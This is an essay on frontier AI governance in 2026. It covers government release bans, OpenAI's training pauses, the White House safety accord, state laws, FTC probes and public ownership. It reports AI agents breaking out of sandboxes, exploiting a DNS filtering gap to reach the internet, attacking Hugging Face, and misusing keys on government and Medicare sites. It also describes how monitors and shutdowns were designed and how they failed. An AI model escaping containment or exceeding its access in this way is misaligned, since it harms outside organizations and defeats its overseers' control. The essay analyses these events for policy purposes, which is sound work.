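The other reading is that commercial and foreign pressure soon forces the government to back down. A long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave officials a reason to settle quickly. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI educator Andrew Ng wrote that the episode was speeding up efforts by businesses and governments to get AI that nobody else could shut down.

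It is harder to show that any of this caused the reversal. No official has said that it did, and the European complaints threatened a loss of business over years rather than immediate harm. The controls also ended just after Anthropic built the filter and accepted Lutnick's conditions, so the government may have lifted them simply because it got what it asked for. Commercial pressure probably affected how long officials were willing to wait and how much they demanded.

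The result looks more like a bargain than a retreat. Anthropic could offer its product again, while the government got earlier access, a share of the company's computing power for testing, and the right to reimpose the ban, but no legal precedent or clear rule. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored but US AI policy is still a mess* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials and labs were discussing "voluntary standards" for cybersecurity. A lab that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release.

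Anthropic wanted firmer oversight. Days before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic still held that position after the government held back its model for 18 days. It objected to the lack of evidence and procedure, so the case is a poor example of a lab resisting government control in principle.

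### Cowen's limits, and what automation might do to them

Soon after the shutdown, Cowen argued in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that the government could not keep up this kind of control for long. He sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which he disclosed in his column about the order, but his argument does not depend on sympathy for the company.

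Cowen argues from the government's own interests. It needs the leading labs to stay in business and sell their shares successfully, which requires foreign customers and researchers. American companies with offices abroad need good AI there. Washington also wants to reward friendly countries with access to its models, which works only if foreigners can normally have access. It has to stay ahead of China while openly published models keep improving. A ban on foreign users is also hard to enforce, since a hostile state can pay an American to use the model. He thinks the government could nationalize the labs but could not run them well.

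He therefore guessed that officials would strengthen some of their own systems, perhaps ask for more safeguards, and let the model return, which is close to what happened. He also expected the same confrontation to recur, with the companies and the government in a weaker position each time. A second case followed within two weeks, but it went more smoothly because officials made their request before the launch and OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had.

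One reply to Cowen is that several of these limits would weaken if AI systems did most of a lab's research. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay on the limits of federal coercion, emphasizes scarce talent and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that researchers never write down. If AI systems had most of that skill, a government that controlled the model and the data centers could continue the research with a small team willing to stay.

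Suppose 40% of a lab's researchers are foreign and a new order drives them all away. The lab loses about 40% of its research capacity if people do all the research, but only about 4% if AI does 90% of it. The loss could be much greater if those researchers do tasks that AI cannot, such as checking whether the AI's results are right. But a threat to leave would frighten officials less than it does now, for the same reason that OpenBrain's employees lose their leverage in AI 2027.

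By June 2026 this was no longer a distant prospect. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* described Fable as very good at AI research and development. Anthropic had made Fable refuse many requests to help improve AI, so the public could use little of that ability, but whoever controlled the unrestricted version could use all of it. That would give a worried government a reason to want control of the lab as well as a veto over its releases.

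Automation would weaken Cowen's other limits less. Foreign customers would still cover part of the labs' costs, allies would still resent being cut off, and competitors abroad would still publish their models. A government that paid for the data centers itself could ignore the lost sales, but it would then be running the kind of national project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Lutnick ordered a product off the market but did not try to run the company that made it, so his order tested the commercial limits but not Cowen's doubt about nationalization.

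## What the labs decided about their own strongest models, August to December 2026

After the government acted against a finished product in June 2026, the next alarming events involved unreleased models inside OpenAI. In July thousands of the company's AI agents hacked their way out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing such models. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for models and data to help them complete an internal test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking abilities.

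Trump's June order offered officials an early look at models close to release. It did not make the labs' own tests safer, so the companies made most of the decisions that followed.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and began restricting its research. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. Kahn dates the pause to late July, but OpenAI announced it on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

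On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company's Preparedness Framework mostly requires safeguards for less capable models before release, but critical models also need them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release them.

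Much of the work on Astra therefore stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems. On August 18, many of the jobs were still on hold. The company was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

OpenAI has not named the person who ordered the pause. Altman presented it as a decision by the company's leaders, who have the final say under its framework. No public evidence suggests that officials asked for it. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That is level 1 at most on the involvement scale.

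OpenAI's own policy partly forced the pause, because it required safeguards that the company did not yet have. OpenAI could change that policy, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was doing so just as the rule for critical models first became burdensome. The changes OpenAI announced in August made its practices stricter.

One of them was much wider monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, roughly a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so a lab that spends $100 million running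 models in training would pay about $20 million more to monitor them.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first critical model and described the safeguards for releasing it.

### The second pause

Less than three weeks later, on September 20, another agent got out of its training environment. OpenAI was training it to search for information in a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

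OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rule, staff should have paused it after about half an hour unless they had confirmed that the alarm was false.

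OpenAI first stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, had rested on a false assumption. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

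The company told the public on September 25 and promised to resume only after it had checked the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. It decided not to continue training the model that had escaped and planned a new run instead. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart about three weeks after it happened.

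OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. The rules that OpenAI published on November 18 went further than those of August. They require a review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from there to release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

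If that system works, it fixes the September failure, in which the alarm sounded promptly but the run continued for hours. It would not help with an escape that the monitors missed. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of the system.

### When officials found out

OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay around the time it told the public. It was much slower to tell Australian authorities that one of its agents had bypassed restrictions on a statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The incident happened in June, and OpenAI notified them in September. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

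By late September OpenAI had also warned US agencies about several incidents from the summer. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) describes agents that found developer keys and used them to collect government data, though all of it was already public. Other agents copied free information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do.

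Senators opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Trump opposed a slowdown. He told reporters that week that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

In June, officials banned Fable 5 over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. In September, the government issued no comparable order, even though a rival lab's agents had attacked real organizations. This does not fit well with the idea that government involvement rises with capability. The lack of an order may be partly because OpenAI had already stopped, which left officials little to order. Export controls are also poorly suited to halting a training run, since they could bar a lab's foreign researchers from the work but not its American ones. Four days after OpenAI announced its second pause, the president and the leading companies signed the White House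 accord, a set of voluntary commitments.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic did not pause. On August 14 it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the reversal of roles, since Anthropic had long been more cautious in public than OpenAI. Anthropic's agents had hacked three organizations during tests, but staff had accidentally left the models connected to the internet, which made the failure easier to fix than OpenAI's.

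Anthropic's greater difficulty concerned the speed of its research. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold that applies if Anthropic either observes AI accelerating progress or expects it to. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, each new model could arrive before people have understood the last one, as happens to OpenBrain in AI 2027.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, got access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

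Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. The redaction is a sensible precaution if the evidence describes research methods, but it also means that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about an important number.

On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company therefore did not concede that METR was right about the present. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence. Lawyers may also have influenced the decision, since a company can be sued for misleading investors about a risk it knows of.

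Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios quotes its reasoning that a pause by one developer while others continued "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic still has to assess the risks, but its leaders decide whether to go ahead. Its commitment to delay a dangerous model applies only if it has a clear lead or its closest rivals all have strong safeguards.

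Neither condition seemed to hold in November. OpenAI's best models were about as capable as Anthropic's, and OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July and again in September. The clause perversely weakens Anthropic's duty to wait when a rival has a poor safety record.

### Who could overrule the executives

Public shareholders will have almost no control over how Anthropic behaves, according to the company's October 26 filing. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share owned by a company of their own.

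According to Fortune's report on the filing, the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

This gives Anthropic's leaders unusual freedom to accept a loss. If they paused training and the share price halved, investors could sell but could not vote them out. The same structure protects them if they keep training against everyone's advice, unless the directors elected by the trustees intervene. OpenAI's directors tried to intervene in 2023 and lost because the staff and a rich outside company backed the chief executive.

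A nonprofit still controls OpenAI, at least formally. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received a slightly larger stake but not that right.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions before allowing this. Besides the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, the terms Delaware announced keep the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power is substantial on paper, but it applies mainly to releases, and the accidents of 2026 happened during tests and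 training. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee had any part in the two pauses.

Founders control the other big American labs more simply. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, in both cases through shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI early in 2026. None of these companies has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit, so the decision to stop a dangerous training run would rest with one or two people, or with the executives they had chosen.

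### Staff who want to stop and investors who don't

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and tests had shown the internal models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

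Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's experience supports this, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. A company that kept its best models to itself would also avoid much of the scrutiny that comes with a release, while its research continued to speed up. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Employees still put pressure on the labs mainly by leaving. By August, OpenAI had lost several people responsible for safety, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led its work on the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the pause. If so, the pause was partly a way to keep employees, but Freedman is an outsider and OpenAI gave other reasons.

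Threats to resign have worked best when nearly everyone agreed, as at OpenAI in 2023. Employees who want to stop training have less leverage than those who wanted Altman back, because no rich company is ready to hire them all to build AI more slowly. Many also own shares and could lose a lot of money in a long pause.

Investors can push the other way without giving orders. Both companies were preparing to list their shares, and each had to show that it could keep selling better models. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those costs were easier to measure than the harm the standards prevented.

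Competition makes all of this worse, because both companies' safety policies have clauses that lower their requirements when rivals are careless. Each company added its clause to avoid being the only one to hold back. As a result, one careless lab could lead several others to loosen their rules.

### Limits that would bind everyone

In August, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him in 2023, welcomed the pause and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

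On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman made a more definite proposal, that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal did not specify the threshold or what a lab would have to do to pass.

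A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. At one in four, the perplexity would be 4. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, and a lab can calculate it with little compute during training, long before it knows everything the finished model can do.

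On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, so he did not reject the idea of limits. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs toward more RL. The last point is serious because RL can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached an agreed perplexity limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use its computing power for RL instead. The work OpenAI had needed to pause was RL runs and agents with tools. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, which would help only if those tests were hard to game.

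The simplest reason for executives to ask for rules that restrict their own companies is that a lab loses less revenue by being cautious when its rivals face the same limits. As a hypothetical example, suppose a three-month pause costs a lab 10% of its revenue if its rivals keep working but only 1% if they stop too, and its leaders think the added safety is worth giving up 5%. They would refuse to pause alone but agree to pause together. OpenAI makes the same argument when it warns that a lab holding back alone can lose ground.

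The proposal has less flattering explanations too. A lab about to sell shares benefits from looking responsible, and a large company can pay for elaborate monitoring more easily than a small one. A limit well above today's best models would not restrict OpenAI for some time, while one just below its strongest internal model would stop OpenAI first and let its competitors catch up. Until the labs agree on a number, it is hard to tell how much the proposal would restrict those who proposed it.

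Such an agreement is also legally risky, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI promised in one policy statement to work on shared standards "with or without government support", but in its October paper it called for government action to change the labs' incentives and help them monitor one another. Executives who want their rivals to slow down too therefore have a reason to involve the government in training decisions, which the companies had so far made on their own.

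## The White House accord, new laws and calls for public ownership, 2026

On September 29, 2026, four days after OpenAI disclosed its second training pause, President Trump hosted the heads of America's largest technology companies for lunch at the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed a short safety agreement with him that has no legal force. California, New York and Illinois had passed binding laws, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating two of the signers, and some critics wanted the government to ban the most advanced AI or to own the companies that build it.

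The name "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is misleading because the agreement covers the frontier models that companies already train and sell, not only future systems much smarter than people. Trump had signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that he discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, and sent a draft to the other executives before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. Two people familiar with the meeting said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch,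 but their companies did not sign.

The companies therefore largely wrote their own terms, and executives who draft rules for their own companies will probably choose ones the companies can meet. Some signers already met some of the terms. OpenAI had a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to its models.

### Four layers of control

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and after release. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". The company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls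 work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

OpenAI's accident of September 20 shows what each layer is for. The first layer included the filter that should have kept the agent off the internet, the monitor that raised the alarm and the automatic shutdown that failed. An internal team doing its job would have tested the shutdown beforehand with a false alarm and found that it didn't work. An outside auditor could have caught the fault if the team had missed it or kept quiet. The board committee would have asked whether anyone had repaired it before the next training run.

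The accord's hacking clause is a response to a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

How much the internal team can do depends on what "empower" means. Under the accord, a company can satisfy the second layer with a team that writes reports or with one that can halt a training run. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Only a team that could halt training would clearly have changed what happened there, because the employees had noticed the problem but could not make anyone act on it.

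The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it more like a finished job.

### Who judges compliance

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. He described the difficulty fairly, but it is also a good reason not to let the companies police themselves without an outside check.

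The accord included no dates. In October Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memo describing the company as a security risk.

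On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance |

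The deadlines are close, but they mostly concern setting up the audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on New Year's Eve, give it access in June and receive its first report in November without missing a deadline. The company might release several new models in that time.

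According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the committee that reviews a company's compliance is part of that company's own board. These committees vary in independence. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its directors, but Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, can replace any director at Meta, including those who judge whether Meta has complied.

The auditors are a better check, provided they are competent and free to report bad news. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from a rule that favored accredited auditors, but the question is a good one, because the accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" without setting qualifications, and the company being audited chooses and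 presumably pays that auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under published standards, and a regulator can punish them for bad work.

AI auditors have no equally settled standards to apply. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor can fairly easily check that an alarm goes off or that staff respond within 30 minutes, but it is much harder to establish that a model is not hiding a dangerous ability from its testers. A clean audit under the accord will therefore be better evidence that a company follows its procedures than that those procedures are enough.

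If an auditor finds a serious fault, the findings go to the board committee. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish them or send them to the government. The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores the findings, hires no auditor or withdraws.

If a signer broke its promises, Trump could still use the breach as a reason for an order like the one against Fable 5. He could also overlook a breach by a company he likes. The accord itself gives officials no access to a model and no say over its release, so signing it does not give a company a higher rating on the involvement scale.

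### State laws with penalties

State laws are binding but make narrower demands. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law and compares it with the other state laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audit rule in Illinois.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
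| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes. Fines alone would not persuade such a lab to delay a profitable model, although a lawsuit by a state attorney general would bring bad publicity and force the lab to hand over documents.

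California's law can also give voluntary promises some force, because a large developer violates the law if it does not follow its own published framework. For example, if a lab's framework says that an outside auditor will test its shutdown system every year, the attorney general can sue if no auditor comes. If the signers copy the accord's four layers into their California frameworks, the state could enforce an agreement that the White House left unenforceable. The signers may instead keep the wording vague to avoid this.

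Illinois goes furthest, as the first state to require by law the kind of audit that the accord leaves to each company's good faith. A company that hires an auditor by the end of 2026 will have a year of practice before the Illinois requirement begins. The accord's third commitment may require little extra of the signers, since they would soon have needed auditors anyway.

How officials apply these laws could matter as much as what legislators wrote. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 affects AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. A lab is unlikely to keep a weaker safety framework for people outside California, because it trains and tests one model for everyone.

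Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the law firm Haug Partners, it would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks before deploying new models. But at the time of the accord, Trump still opposed federal legislation. Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House task force's report, and that consensus was elusive. AI has changed quickly, but the same objection would apply to almost any AI law, because Congress will never write one faster than the labs build models.

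### What the FTC can compel

Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law and was already investigating two of the companies present.

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

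The FTC can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company that thinks a demand is too broad can ask the FTC to narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. These demands bind named companies, so they are level 4 on the involvement scale, but they don't stop any model from being trained or sold. They could reveal more about a lab than months of voluntary meetings, because lying under oath is a crime.

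The FTC has much less power over the models themselves. It cannot license them, and it cannot halt a training run merely because the run is dangerous. It has to show that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. Conduct is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something important to them, and unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

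The FTC would probably find deception easier to prove than unfairness. If a lab told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when the auditor had not yet started, the FTC could call that a false claim about the product, even though the accord that inspired the claim was voluntary. The FTC would have a weaker case if the company had made a promise in good faith and then failed to keep it.

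The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It can obtain an order governing the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and seek fines if the company breaks the order. Such orders can apply to AI models. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

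Labs also face pressure from private lawsuits. Duball, citing Wired, reports that a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even if its agents acted on their own. If courts agree, a lab would have to consider the cost of an agent's escape before starting a risky test, even if no official was monitoring it.

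### What the companies asked for

In June, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, which went further than the accord he signed. The assessors would judge how dangerous the model is and the government would decide what to do about it, whereas officials did both when they took Fable 5 off the market. A president who wanted to punish a company would first need independent experts to find something wrong with its model.

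Technical assessment alone can't determine whether a risk is "unacceptable". Suppose assessors estimate that a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a disaster within a year. They can explain how they reached the number, but whether 1% is too high depends on the model's benefits and on what competitors are about to release. Either the law sets the limit in advance, when lawmakers know little about future models, or someone with political authority has to judge each case.

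OpenAI asked for documented safety cases and shared capability limits. These requests focused more on the period before a model is finished, which is when OpenAI's own agents had escaped.

Microsoft, which had not signed the accord, made one of the firmest requests. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of models "at the true frontier" before release. Microsoft also wants a debate about whether to ban the most dangerous AI capabilities. It would combine government tests with checks by the developer and qualified outsiders, and increase scrutiny as the risk grows.

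This would make the voluntary testing in Trump's June order a legal requirement. It would burden Microsoft less than some of its competitors, because the strongest models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, so delays there would hurt it too. Compulsory testing would need far more government experts than voluntary testing, since a company legally required to wait can fairly complain if nobody is available to test its model.

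All three companies wanted the government to have more authority than the accord gives it. They also wanted known procedures, because they had seen in June what officials could do without them.

### The argument over public ownership

Some people concluded that regulation would not be enough. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who covers national security, has argued for nationalizing the AI companies.

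A good argument for public ownership is that shareholders gain when a lab releases a stronger model early, while everyone bears the risk of a cyberattack or a loss of control. An owner that answers to the public could accept a long pause without worrying about the share price. Ownership would also bring the government's role into the open. By late 2026 officials were already influencing releases through phone calls, private letters and an unpublished testing framework. A public AI agency would need a budget from Congress, which could question its director and investigate its failures.

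Adam Thierer bases his case against government control on the freedom to experiment. Competing companies try many ideas at once, and a company that guesses wrong loses its own money. A public monopoly would try fewer ideas, and officials would have little reason to admit that a favored project had failed. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants rapid progress, but it is less persuasive to people who support nationalization because they think progress is too fast.

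Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticized the shutdown of Fable 5, gives a warning that is harder for them to answer. He fears what a state could do if it alone controlled the best AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the danger. Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a private company with other customers. Its refusal led to a public argument and two court cases, from which outsiders learned what officials had asked for. If the Pentagon had owned the model, an employee who objected could have resigned or gone to the press, but the Pentagon could have gone ahead anyway.

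Supporters of nationalization can reply that private ownership also concentrates power, and that voters cannot remove Zuckerberg or Musk. That is true, but customers can leave Meta for a competitor, and the government can restrain it. Nobody outside a government monopoly would have a comparable model to check what it was doing. Courts and elections could still restrain the government, but slowly. Ball's objection seems stronger as long as several labs remain close in capability. It would be much weaker if one company pulled far ahead and no law could restrain it.

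Sacks has accused the labs of inviting a takeover, and the charge has some logic. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A government that believes such a warning will find it hard to justify private control of the technology, and a politician who wants control for other reasons can quote the warning.

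Even so, the charge does not show that the warnings are false or that the labs should stop making them. Anthropic would have broken securities law if it had hidden a risk it considered real. Keeping quiet until a disaster happened would also invite a takeover, probably amid much more anger. A dangerous product also does not have to belong to the state. The US government certifies airliners without owning Boeing, and Amodei's proposal is closer to that arrangement than to nationalization.

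### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Courts normally understand this as the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. Owners can claim what they lost, but not what the property will be worth to the government.

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion. That is modest for late 2026, when OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and Anthropic's prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Buying the whole company would cost about $7,500 per American household. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, the interest would be $40 billion a year. Taking 51% of the shares would cost at least $510 billion and leave the other owners free to sue over how the government ran the company.

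In return for its money, the government would own a business with paying customers. But if it closed that business to use the computing power for defense or safety research, taxpayers would have bought a trillion-dollar company and given up most of its income. The purchase would also enrich many of the employees the government most needed to keep. If 5,000 employees together owned a tenth of the shares, each would receive $20 million on average, and the new agency would have to persuade them to stay on a government salary.

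Officials might try to lower the lab's price before taking it over. If they banned its main product, the lab's value fell from $1 trillion to $600 billion, and the government offered that lower amount, the owners would demand the other $400 billion. Courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the planned takeover itself, so the owners would have a good claim if they could show that the ban was part of the plan. If the ban had been a separate safety measure, the lower price might stand.

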